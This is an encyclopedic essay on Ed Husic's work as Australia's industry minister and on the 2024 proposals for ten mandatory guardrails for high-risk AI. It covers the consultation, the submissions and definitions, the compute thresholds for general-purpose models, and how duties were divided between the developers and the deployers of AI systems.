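# Ed Husic and Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

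## Ed Husic as minister and the consultation on AI, 2022 to 2025

Ed Husic is an Australian Labor politician who, as Minister for Industry and Science from June 2022 to May 2025, led the federal government's work on rules for artificial intelligence. In September 2024 he released a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails, such as testing and human oversight, for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails never became law, and the government dropped them in December 2025, after Husic had left the ministry. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a new set of legislated AI standards, and in November the government announced binding rules for frontier AI companies, which make the most capable models. Australia had no AI-specific statute when Husic took office. Businesses that used AI were subject to general laws, such as those on privacy,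 consumer protection and discrimination, and the policy question throughout his term was whether those laws were enough.

Husic, born in Sydney in 1970, came to politics through the union movement. Parliament of Australia's *Hon Ed Husic MP* lists two periods at the Communications, Electrical and Plumbing Union, the second as national president from 2006 to 2010, with corporate and political staff jobs in between. He has held the western Sydney seat of Chifley since 2010. In opposition, he was Labor's spokesman on the digital economy from 2016 to 2019 and, for part of that time, also its spokesman on the future of work. He was industry minister from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025.

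### The consultation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months into Husic's term. He commissioned the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the prime minister, to report quickly on generative AI, and published its Rapid Response Information Report on 1 June 2023. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' release, *Safe and responsible AI*, the report assessed risks and opportunities to give the coming debate a scientific basis. It did not settle what the law should be. In a television interview published by the department as *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, the interviewer raised the report's concerns and asked about disinformation and loss of trust in democracy. Husic agreed that the threat was a big one and described himself as neither an evangelist nor a catastrophist.

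He released a discussion paper on the policy question the same day. It surveyed existing rules in Australia and overseas, looked for gaps, and suggested a risk-based approach, in which obligations grow with the harm a system could do. Comment closed on 4 August 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, as well as 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

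Almost everyone who made a submission wanted the government to act, but they disagreed about how. Husic described the two camps in *Unlocking the potential of AI for Australian industry*, a speech he gave on the day the submissions were published. Most technology companies preferred to update existing laws, and pointed out how many already applied to AI. Consumer and human rights groups, and members of the public, leaned towards new laws. The Centre for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a network of university researchers, had found at least ten areas of existing law that had not kept up with AI, from copyright to the rules for financial advisers. Either side could use that finding, since the government could fix the gaps by amending existing laws or by passing a new one.

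The Australian Government published its first response to the consultation, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), on 17 January 2024. It recorded broad agreement among the submissions that voluntary commitments from companies are insufficient where a system can cause harm. The government itself concluded that existing laws do not adequately prevent harm before it happens, and that AI makes decisions at a speed and scale that can make the damage impossible to undo. The government was not worried about most uses of AI, and wanted low-risk uses, such as monitoring biodiversity and automating internal business processes, to continue "largely unimpeded".

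The document made a weaker commitment than Husic did when he launched it that day. In it, the government promised only to consult on the case for mandatory guardrails and the form they might take. One passage commits the government to considering what mandatory safeguards are appropriate, and another to considering whether they are appropriate at all. Husic spoke at the launch of mandatory guardrails "that will be announced this year", according to the department's transcript, *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* (2024).

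It did promise three things straight away: a voluntary safety standard, work with industry on labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. The department named the group's twelve members in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). They included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO; Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales; Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute; the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Jeannie Paterson and Nicolas Suzor; and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. Most members were university researchers. None was listed as an employee of a large technology company, although Husic had said in January that he wanted people from industry alongside regulatory experts and civil society.

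The group first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ran only to 30 June. Its job was to advise the department on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The government intended to set up a permanent advisory body later, according to the terms of reference quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). Lawyers Weekly (2024) reported that Paul Fletcher, the opposition's spokesman on the digital economy, called the temporary group a missed opportunity. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), from the ADM+S research centre, where several of the group's members worked, credits the group with leading the development of the proposals paper.

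Husic released that paper on 5 September 2024, together with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that businesses could use immediately. The paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI, the ten guardrails and three legal routes for imposing them, including an AI Act covering the whole economy. The public had four weeks to respond.

### Husic's case for rules

Husic told reporters that morning that governments had long held "a pretty permissive view about technology", and that those days were over. In the department's transcript, *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he traces the change to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England the previous November. He had made the argument before the summit, however. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) quotes him telling the ABC in August 2023 that the era of self-regulation was over. In January 2024 he gave Google as an example,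 saying it grew strong in the late 1990s because it could crawl the internet, collect its data and train its systems on it. He doubted that anyone would allow the same thing now.

Husic also argued that a common rule would help companies restrain themselves. At Bletchley, he said, some of the biggest names in generative AI had told governments that they could not do so alone, because they answered to shareholders and would not do one thing while their rivals did another. A journalist told him that smaller companies suspected the large ones of welcoming regulation in order to lock in their lead. Husic accepted that this was a real danger and called the balance "devilishly tricky", but the only safeguard he offered was choosing advisers with differing views. He answered the more general worry that rules stifle invention by citing medicines and airlines, two industries that keep improving under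 strict regulation.

Most advanced AI comes from abroad, and Australians can download it from an app store whatever the government decides. Husic wanted to "harmonise wherever we can and localise where we should"; by September he was describing this as working with other countries where possible and regulating at home where necessary. He had been more ambitious at first. In June 2023, How's *Australia should be an AI regulation world leader* reported that he hoped to build a legal model other countries could adopt. Seven months later, he described innovation as taking what others had done and improving on it.

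Husic mostly talked about trust to business audiences. In his 2023 speech he cited a survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which 40 per cent of Australians trusted the use of AI at work and 35 per cent thought there were enough safeguards. In another survey, by Boston Consulting Group, Australian companies and agencies rated their own AI maturity at 3.5 out of 10. He linked the two findings: "If you don't trust it, you're not going to use it." On this reasoning, rules would help business because they would make customers, staff and small firms willing to rely on AI.

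The surveys show a wary public and slow adoption, but they can't show that a law would change either. In the same speech, Husic named other obstacles to adoption: cost, complexity, and managers without the technical knowledge to choose well. The interim response added poor IT infrastructure and regulatory uncertainty. Regulatory uncertainty partly supports his case, since firms that don't know what the rules will be have a reason to wait. But a clear decision against new rules would also have ended the uncertainty, and the long consultation prolonged it.

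At the September press conference, Husic cited newer figures from the Responsible AI Index, published by the government's National AI Centre. About 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third were following best practice. Husic wanted to close that gap. The gap is a good reason to doubt firms' assessments of their own conduct, but a weaker reason for compulsion, because a company that means well and does not know what to do needs instructions first, and the voluntary standard already supplied those. The case for binding duties rested more on how severe the harm could be. Husic's usual example was recruitment software that discriminates by race, gender or age. He also referred repeatedly to Robodebt, an automated scheme that an earlier government used to pursue welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe. He said that people caught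 up in it could not get a decision properly reviewed, and that the guardrails would require a way to challenge such decisions.

Husic wanted more AI in the economy, and said so at nearly every appearance. Productivity growth had been slow for twenty years despite the spread of computers, and he hoped automation would help lift it. The estimates he used were large and came partly from interested parties. McKinsey estimated the gain from automation at $170 billion to $600 billion a year by 2030. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, estimated the gain from generative AI alone at $45 billion to $115 billion a year, a range the department repeated in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024).

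As a former union official, he was less relaxed about how employers would pursue those gains. In January 2024 he said that businesses tend to bring in new technology without thinking about its effect on their workers, and that AI was now putting pressure on white-collar jobs as earlier machines had on farm and factory work. He was sceptical of the gloomier forecasts, which had been around for decades. When asked which guardrails he wanted for jobs, he talked about training and about work that the employment minister, Tony Burke, was doing. His guardrails were meant to protect people from bad hiring or firing decisions, while protecting jobs from automation was left to other policies.

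### The complaint about delay

By September 2024 the government had been consulting, on and off, for fifteen months. Fletcher and Coleman (2024), the opposition's spokesmen on the digital economy and on communications, called its approach "meandering and indecisive" and the proposals paper "yet another discussion paper", which they noted came seven months after the appointment of the expert group. They asked for decisions and for more skilled people, in a country that produced fewer than 200 PhDs in AI a year, but they did not propose any rule that Labor should have adopted.

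Critics outside party politics also criticised the delay. Walsh, soon to join the expert group, observed in UNSW BusinessThink's *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?* that the European Union had begun drafting its rules in 2020, which showed how far behind Australia was. On a day when Husic had declined to give a date for the new rules, Brookes reported in *‘Light on and late’* that experts wanted faster progress, accompanied by public investment.

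Husic defended the government's pace when journalists questioned it. In November 2023, in the department's *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, the presenter asked him why Australia was taking so long. He replied that the consultation had already produced broad agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough. He said the disagreement was over the form of regulation, and he hoped to finish that work "in the very near future". In January 2024 he compared Australia with its peers, saying that the EU would rely on voluntary arrangements until its law took effect, Canada was still working on its bill, and the United States had acted through executive orders. In September 2024 he said that the government had opened its consultation roughly six months after ChatGPT appeared, and that businesses could start using the voluntary standard that day.

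The comparison with other countries was reasonable in January 2024 but weaker by September, because the EU AI Act had entered into force in August. Husic still could not say when the guardrails would apply or whether breaking them would bring a fine, since both questions were part of the new consultation. In *Sleepers awakening*, a later essay on Labor's AI policy, Thomas (2026) credits Husic with progress towards a broad framework covering safety, discrimination, accountability and transparency, but judges that Australia "wavered" while Europe moved ahead. Thomas attributes this partly to the difficulty of regulating a general-purpose technology that keeps changing, and partly to the return of a Trump administration hostile to foreign regulation of American companies, though only the first reason applied for most of Husic's term.

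### Summits

The international half of Husic's formula consisted of declarations that were not legally binding. He and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, represented Australia at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to the department's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, the signatories affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Australia also backed joint testing of the next generation of models and an annual scientific report on frontier AI, and Fox represented it on the panel overseeing the report.

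A second summit followed in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where Australia agreed to a leaders' declaration, a statement of intent on the science of AI safety and a ministerial statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement. Australia also undertook to join a network of the public institutes that several governments were creating to test AI models. It had no such institute, so the department took on the coordination itself (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November with ten founding members, and its mission statement allows for "government mandated offices"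 as well as institutes.

Officials led Australia's delegation to the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) names Helen Wilson, one of its deputy secretaries, and Lynette Wood, the ambassador to France, among those present. At the summit, Australia signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

### Money and capability

Another criticism was that the government focused too much on risk and invested too little in Australian AI. At the September press conference, a journalist told Husic that Walsh and Anton van den Hengel, another leading AI researcher, both thought the country was massively underinvesting. Walsh's criticism was awkward for Husic because Walsh had just spent months advising the government on the guardrails. Husic said he respected the experts and pointed to the National Reconstruction Fund, a government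 investment fund in which he had championed a $1 billion target for critical technologies. "I don't think a billion dollars is anything to sneeze at," he said. He added that around 500 Australian firms were developing AI and that nothing prevented one of them from building a large language model, though OpenAI's had taken billions in mostly private money. Firms, he said, needed to come forward with solid business cases.

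That reply addressed only part of the complaint. The target covered critical technologies in general, and an investment fund that waits for proposals promising a return serves a different purpose from a research grant.

Direct spending on AI was much smaller. The interim response put AI initiatives in the 2023–24 Budget at $75.7 million:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Graduate programs in AI and emerging technologies (continued funding) | $34.5 million |
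| Wider role for the National AI Centre | $21.6 million |
| AI Adopt program for small and medium businesses | $17 million |
| National AI Centre, from an earlier budget | $2.6 million |

So less than $39 million of the total was new. The $41 million that Husic advertised when he launched the discussion paper matches the combined funding for the centre and the Adopt program, including the older $2.6 million.

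Both went mainly towards getting existing businesses to use AI. The Adopt program paid for centres that train small and medium firms and help them decide where the technology is worth buying. The National AI Centre, which moved from CSIRO into Husic's department during his term, coordinated the local industry and led work on the voluntary standard. This spending matched his view that slow adoption was the main economic problem, but it did little for researchers who wanted Australia to build its own models.

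In December 2024 Husic promised a National AI Capability Plan by the end of 2025, covering investment, skills and domestic capability. The following month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American systems at a reported fraction of their training cost. Husic publicly urged Australians to be careful with it because questions about its handling of data and privacy remained open. He left the ministry on 12 May 2025, with the Capability Plan unwritten and no bill on the guardrails before Parliament.

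## Which AI systems the 2024 proposals would have covered

The guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI. In its 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two categories of it. The first was AI with a known or foreseeable use that could do serious harm. The second was models that can do so many things that nobody can foresee all the risks.

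The guardrails would also have applied only to AI systems. The department defined AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and contrasted it with simpler software that follows rules set in advance. The guardrails might therefore not have covered Robodebt, one of Husic's examples. The scheme averaged a person's annual income across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This is a fixed formula that arguably involves no inference. The Attorney-General's Department was working separately on a legal framework for automated government decisions, in response to the royal commission into Robodebt.

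### Risk by use

For the first route, the department proposed six principles:

| Principle | What an organisation would consider | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Human rights | Unjustified harm to rights in Australian law or in treaties Australia has joined | Résumé software that discriminated against women applying for engineering jobs |
| (b) Health and safety | Physical or mental harm to an individual | A pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin |
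| (c) Legal effects | Adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on an individual | Decisions on housing or finance where people cannot opt out |
| (d) Groups | Harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups | Image generators trained on First Nations art without the artists' permission |
| (e) Society | Harm to the economy, society, environment or rule of law | A cloned voice of Joe Biden urging voters to skip a primary |
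| (f) Severity and extent | How serious and widespread the harms under (a) to (e) would be | Disproportionate effects on women or on culturally diverse communities |

An organisation would weigh the six principles together. Under the last principle, it would consider who might be harmed, how many people, how badly, how likely the harm was, and how well existing safeguards reduced it. The department set no weights and no score at which a system became high-risk. Because existing safeguards counted, a company could cite its human reviewers to show that a system was not high-risk, and would then have no duty under the guardrails to keep them.

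The department worked through some borderline cases. Software that scans CVs and decides whether an applicant is suitable would be high-risk, because it affects a person's access to work and may discriminate against whole groups. Software that pre-fills payroll from attendance records probably would not be. A payroll error can hurt someone, but the software copies hours already worked rather than determining who gets a chance at a job. Automated rostering fell between the two, and could be high-risk if, for example, it ignored an employee's caring duties.

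Facial recognition could be high-risk depending on its use. Unlocking a personal phone with it is not high-risk, but using it to decide who can get a government service engages principle (c), and also principle (a) if the system misidentifies some groups more than others. The department cited research in which women with darker skin had the highest error rates. It reached no firm view on whether national retailers' scanning of customers' faces to deter theft was high-risk, since that would depend on what they did with the results.

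The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by mid-October. Several bodies thought the principles too loose. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, complained in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) that it was unclear whether a system had to trigger one principle, several or all of them to count as high-risk. If one was enough, principles (a) and (e) could cover systems with little real risk.

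The department wanted organisations to weigh the principles as a whole and included principle (f) to screen out minor harms, but two careful firms could still reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* raised a harder case, in which a machine-learning forecast is one of many inputs to a policy decision. The possible harm looks extensive because the decision may affect the whole economy, yet the forecast may have little influence on the decision. The department's list of factors did not directly address how much a system contributes to the final decision.

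The AIIA's remedy went too far in the other direction. The group wanted the high-risk label reserved for systems that pose a clear and imminent threat of harm, with the emphasis on principle (b). A CV scanner that rejects older applicants poses no imminent threat to safety, so this test could have exempted the system the department was most sure was high-risk.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made a more fundamental objection in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It argued that the risk of using AI should be measured against what would happen without it, not against a perfect world. A self-driving car should be compared with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town perhaps with having no tool. By the same reasoning, a CV scanner should be compared with recruiters, who have biases of their own.

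This is a strong argument against banning useful systems, but a weaker one against calling them high-risk. Companies could still have sold high-risk systems if they met duties such as testing, which would have shown them whether a scanner was fairer than their recruiters. The commission's point about cost still holds, because testing is worth requiring only if it prevents enough harm to justify the expense.

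Ai Group, an employers' association, disliked the single yes-or-no label. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) recommends something closer to Australia's graded fire danger ratings. A scale would inform customers, but it would change a company's legal position only if higher ratings carried greater duties.

It was also unclear who would make the assessment. In a September briefing, *TCA Summary*, the Tech Council of Australia told its members that whether organisations would assess themselves was still undecided. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) assumed in the Human Technology Institute's submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, that they would, and expected even conscientious organisations to make mistakes. They proposed letting an organisation ask a regulator to confirm or correct its assessment, and making that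 review compulsory in some settings, such as weapons. Ed Santow, one of the four authors, had sat on the government's expert group.

One suggestion was to tie the definition of harm to the human rights treaties named in a 2011 federal statute. Australia has no national human rights act, so principle (a) relied on discrimination laws and treaties. In *Guardrails for High-risk AI*, the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the principle and wanted any final test to refer expressly to both domestic and international law. Decades of treaty interpretation would have made the test more certain, but the treaties mainly bind governments, so a company selling rostering software would have needed guidance to apply them.

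### Principles or a list

The European Union and Canada had both chosen to list high-risk uses, and the department asked whether Australia should do the same. The department leaned towards principles instead, because a list can include harmless uses and go out of date, but it left open putting a list in legislation or official guidance.

| | EU AI Act | AIDA, with the amendments proposed in 2023 | Australian proposals |
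|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | A list that includes biometrics, education, employment, essential services, migration and courts | A list that includes biometrics, employment, services, courts and online content moderation | Six principles, illustrated with examples |
| General-purpose models | Some duties for all, and more for those posing "systemic risk" | Duties for all | Guardrails for all, with a threshold under discussion |
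| Later history | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Lapsed in January 2025 | Dropped in December 2025 |

The EU AI Act exempts listed uses that pose little risk from its high-risk category. A system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals cannot be exempt. The Reserve Bank's forecasting model would not have needed an exemption, since economic forecasting is not a listed use.

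Farthing and colleagues argued against relying on a list alone. If the list covered all of health care, they said, software that manages stationery in a hospital would count as high-risk. A supermarket system that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might be left out because supermarkets seem harmless. These are good arguments against listing whole sectors, but the EU lists particular uses within sectors. Its health entries cover uses such as determining eligibility for care and sorting emergency calls, which excludes managing stationery, and its biometric entries apply in supermarkets too.

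The argument for listing high-risk uses was that businesses could look up whether their AI systems were covered. Per Capita, in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), wanted the government to specify the high-risk activities. The Law Society of New South Wales, in *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), preferred principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples under each. Swinburne University of Technology (2024) also supported a list that the government could update, provided the list did not determine the definition of high risk. The Productivity Commission warned that an incomplete list gives false certainty, but accepted that examples could help if regulators kept them current.

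Most of these bodies therefore wanted both principles and examples, but they disagreed over whether the list of examples should be binding. A company whose product was missing from a binding list could safely ignore the guardrails until Parliament or a minister updated it, whereas under a non-binding list the company would still have to work through the six principles, which firms had found so uncertain. The EU's combination of a binding list and carve-outs gives firms more certainty but needs regular revision.

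Farthing and colleagues also wanted the assessment to include a system's likely public benefits. Considering benefits would help a regulator decide whether to ban a system, but it is a poor way to decide whether to test one, because a valuable system, such as a diagnostic tool, may also be dangerous.

The department had argued that similarity to the EU and Canada would lower costs for companies working across borders. That argument soon weakened. Canada's AIDA died with the rest of Bill C-27 when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. The EU's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August. Its duties for most listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both sets of duties, to December 2027 at the latest for listed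 uses and August 2028 at the latest for products.

### Defence and banned uses

The department proposed to treat defence and national security separately from civilian AI, as the EU and the United States did, but did not say how. Farthing and colleagues opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security agencies, because those agencies use some of the most dangerous systems, including weapons and intrusive surveillance. They suggested that an agency should apply to an independent body for each exception, much as police apply for a warrant.

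Their precedent was the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, which lets the Chief of the Defence Force declare that particular provisions do not apply to particular activities. One such declaration removes the duty to report deaths and injuries immediately during overseas operations. The Act is a precedent for narrow military exemptions, but not for having an independent body grant them, because the defence chief makes the declaration and a minister approves it.

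The EU also bans some uses, such as systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The department proposed no bans but asked whether Australia needed any. The Law Society of New South Wales saw merit in banning practices whose risks cannot be mitigated, and suggested doing so through regulations, which are easier to change than an Act. It wanted tighter wording than the EU's, because terms such as "untargeted" scraping of faces and "emotion recognition" are open to interpretation. Farthing and colleagues proposed letting a minister prohibit a technology that unjustifiably restricts human rights.

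Even the AIIA drew up what it called a blacklist, covering social scoring used to deny people services, predictive policing based solely on profiling, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. It also described these as examples of high-risk uses, so it was unclear whether it wanted them banned. The Productivity Commission argued that bans on general-purpose technologies remove the benefits along with the harms, and preferred better enforcement of existing laws. That objection has less force against a ban on a single use, such as social scoring, because the underlying model would remain available for other uses.

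### General-purpose models

The department defined a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. It based the wording on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and focused on what a model can do rather than what its developer intends. It put these models in a separate category because by the time anyone can foresee a particular harm from one, it may be too late to prevent it. The developer of a CV scanner, by contrast, knows what the product is for and can check it for bias before selling it.

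The paper was inconsistent about which general-purpose AI (GPAI) models the guardrails would cover. It introduced the category as relating only to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but eleven pages later it proposed guardrails for all GPAI models. In the consultation questions, the department asked whether the guardrails should apply to every GPAI model, and whether a technical threshold or the advice of a scientific panel would be a better way to identify the risky ones.

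The Reserve Bank of Australia used the example of a flower classifier to show how broadly the definition of general-purpose AI could be read. A simple statistical model that classifies flowers is narrow AI, but someone can rework it to classify trees. The paper called a model narrow if it needed redesigning for other problems and general if people could adapt it, but it did not explain the difference between redesigning and adapting. A reasonable court might well have refused to treat a flower classifier as general-purpose. The EU avoids the problem by requiring a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

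The technical thresholds were 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The paper's glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but these thresholds make sense only as the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk. Only a handful of models had reached that level, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The higher figure matched a reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

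The choice between them mattered. A common estimate of training operations multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data, and then by six. The six covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released six weeks before the proposals paper, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

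405 billion × 15.6 trillion × 6 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The lower threshold would have caught it and the higher one would have missed it.

The AIIA objected that the EU's threshold confuses computing power with risk and would soon be obsolete. DeepSeek's V3 model, the basis of the one released in January 2025, soon provided evidence for this. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the lower threshold, yet it competed with models that cost much more. Compute is a useful first filter because it is easy to measure before a model is released, but a regulator would also need the power to add models based on their test results or number of users.

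Few of the submissions on this point supported the full proposal. The AIIA opposed treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, citing customer service chatbots and small language models as examples of low-risk uses. Ai Group found the inclusion of general-purpose AI understandable but wanted clearer indicators. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia saw merit in limiting AI-specific law to high-risk and general-purpose uses for now. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its submission, an advocacy group supported real obligations for frontier developers but warned that a single set of rules for every model and company would regulate too much, too little or both. Farthing and colleagues had not reached a view.

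The Productivity Commission disagreed with the department's reasoning, arguing that rules based on hypothetical harms would be either ineffective or too broad, and that Australia should wait and address real risks as they emerged. Waiting works when a harm starts small and someone can reverse it, but it works badly for a model that millions of people have already downloaded, because no regulator can recall the copies. This problem justifies early duties only for models powerful enough to do serious harm in unexpected ways, not for a small language model that answers questions about parcel deliveries. It therefore supports a threshold of some kind, closer to the narrower scope of the frontier rules announced in 2026 than to the department's proposal to cover every GPAI model.

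## What the ten guardrails required and how they could have become law

The ten guardrails were meant to prevent harm, so many of the duties would have applied before anyone used a high-risk system. The guardrails required processes, such as testing and keeping records, but not specific results, such as a maximum error rate. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided the duties between developers and deployers according to who was best placed to deal with each risk.

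Suppose a software company builds a CV scanner and sells it to an employer, which uses it to choose whom to interview. The company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Under Attachment E of the proposals paper, they would have shared the work roughly like this:

| Guardrail | Developer of the scanner | Employer using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes roles, compliance strategy and staff training | Publishes who oversees the scanner |
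| 2. Risk management | Identifies and reduces risks | Follows instructions and manages risks of its own use |
| 3. Data | Checks and secures training and test data | Does the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Tests before release and keeps refining | Monitors the scanner for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Builds in ways to understand and intervene | Trains the people who oversee it |
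| 6. Disclosure | Makes AI-generated content possible to label | Tells applicants that AI helps decide |
| 7. Challenge | No duty listed | Handles complaints |
| 8. Supply chain | Explains capabilities, limits and risks | Reports incidents to the developer |
| 9. Records | Documents data, design, training and tests | Documents its use of the scanner |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Completes one before release | New assessment if it retrains the scanner |

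The developer has more to do because the employer cannot see the training data or repair the model. But the line between developer and deployer was unclear. The draft definition of a developer included anyone who adapts a model, so an employer that retrained the scanner on its own hiring records might have taken on the developer's duties too. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change before that happened. The AIIA raised a harder case, in which a system keeps learning from the results of its use and the employer becomes a developer without deciding to change anything. The EU's test is whether a deployer has substantially modified the system or put its own name on it, and that employer would probably not have met it.

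### Governance, risk and data

Under guardrail 1, both companies would have had to write down who was responsible for what, how they would comply and how they trained their staff. The organisation would have remained accountable, so the employer could not have shifted the blame to one recruiter. The paper contradicted itself on whether organisations had to publish this information. One sentence required publication only where it served the public interest, such as for a widely used system, and the next paragraph required it of everyone.

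Guardrail 2 called for a continuing process to find foreseeable risks, remove them where possible and contain the rest. The department wanted this to cover effects on people as well as technical faults, and suggested that employers include workers when assessing AI for the workplace. The developer of a CV scanner, for example, might discover that it marks applicants down for career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers. The employer would have to consider how it used the scores, since letting the scanner reject people outright is riskier than letting it suggest an order for reading CVs. The developer of a general-purpose model would have had much more to do, because it would have had to address the risks of every foreseeable use by its clients.

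Guardrail 3 required data to be lawful, secure, representative and fit for purpose. If the scanner learned from the past decisions of firms that mostly hired men, its developer would have had to identify and reduce that bias. The guardrail also required developers to consider Indigenous peoples' rights over their data and culture, and to disclose their data sources.

The AIIA objected to disclosure, arguing that training data is commercially valuable and that seeing it would not tell an employer whether the scanner works, whereas testing the scanner's outputs would. That is right about performance, but testing outputs cannot show whether the developer obtained the data legally. Farthing and colleagues gave an Australian example from 2021, when the Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI had broken privacy law by collecting people's faces from the web, and held the Australian Federal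 Police responsible for its own use of the company's tool. A buyer that can be liable for using a tool needs to know where the data came from.

### Testing and human oversight

Under guardrail 4, a developer would have tested its model against measurable targets before release and then monitored it for changes in performance. The department's example was checking whether facial recognition is equally accurate for different social groups. For the scanner, the equivalent would be comparing the scores of men and women with similar qualifications. The department expected methods to vary with the system and to draw on technical standards. It did not say how large a gap would count as failure, so two developers could have complied while tolerating very different amounts of bias.

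Farthing and colleagues proposed that an employer should be able to rely on the developer's tests as long as it used the scanner as intended, and should run its own tests otherwise. Ai Group argued that continued monitoring after the sale would tie the two businesses together for longer than an ordinary purchase does, and could keep small developers out of the market. This concern is reasonable, but some of a scanner's faults will only appear when real applicants use it, and the employer would need the developer to fix them.

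The same guardrail contained one of the paper's two main provisions aimed at powerful models. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to evaluate the model's parameters, training data and architecture, and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, including unintended abilities. If they found something dangerous, guardrail 2 would have required them to reduce the risk and, in severe cases, perhaps to reconsider releasing the model. Neither guardrail gave the government power to stop a release, so the decision would have stayed with the company.

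Guardrail 5 would have required meaningful human oversight. The developer would have had to design the scanner so that people could understand it and step in, and the employer would have had to make sure its recruiters had the skills to do so. The department accepted that involving a person in every decision might be impractical, or even make a system less reliable. In those cases, someone should be able to review and reverse the decision later. This would help a rejected applicant only if the review happened before the employer filled the job.

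After the paper came out, Husic said that AI that did not behave as expected might need a "kill switch". The guardrails did not expressly include one. Farthing and colleagues quoted the remark but were undecided, reasoning that a system that needs an emergency switch is already dangerous and that earlier testing should have caught the problem. They recommended an eleventh guardrail requiring a plan for retiring high-risk systems, including deleting data and warning the people who depend on them. They wanted the government to consider whether that plan should include a kill switch.

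### Disclosure and complaints

Guardrail 6 would have required organisations to tell people when AI made or informed a decision about them, tell them when they were dealing directly with an AI system, and use "best efforts" to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable. For a job applicant, the first requirement matters most, because they otherwise have no way of knowing that software read their CV.

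The labelling duty was weak. Each organisation would have chosen the available method it judged best, with reference to technical standards. The department had a good reason for allowing this, because even the most advanced watermarks have technical drawbacks. One alternative it described was Content Credentials, a free system that attaches a record of a file's origin to the file itself. But a company that made little effort could have defended its choice as its best assessment, and only a regulator with technical expertise could have challenged it. The Australian guardrail would also have left out low-risk AI, which the EU and Canada had included in their transparency duties.

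Under guardrail 7, the employer would have had to set up an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for handling complaints, and give applicants enough information to make a meaningful challenge. Attachment E gave the developer no duty under this guardrail, so an applicant who suspected age discrimination would have complained to the company that had rejected them. Farthing and colleagues supported the guardrail but wanted people to be able to take complaints to regulators and courts as well. They also wanted developers and deployers to be able to explain any decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

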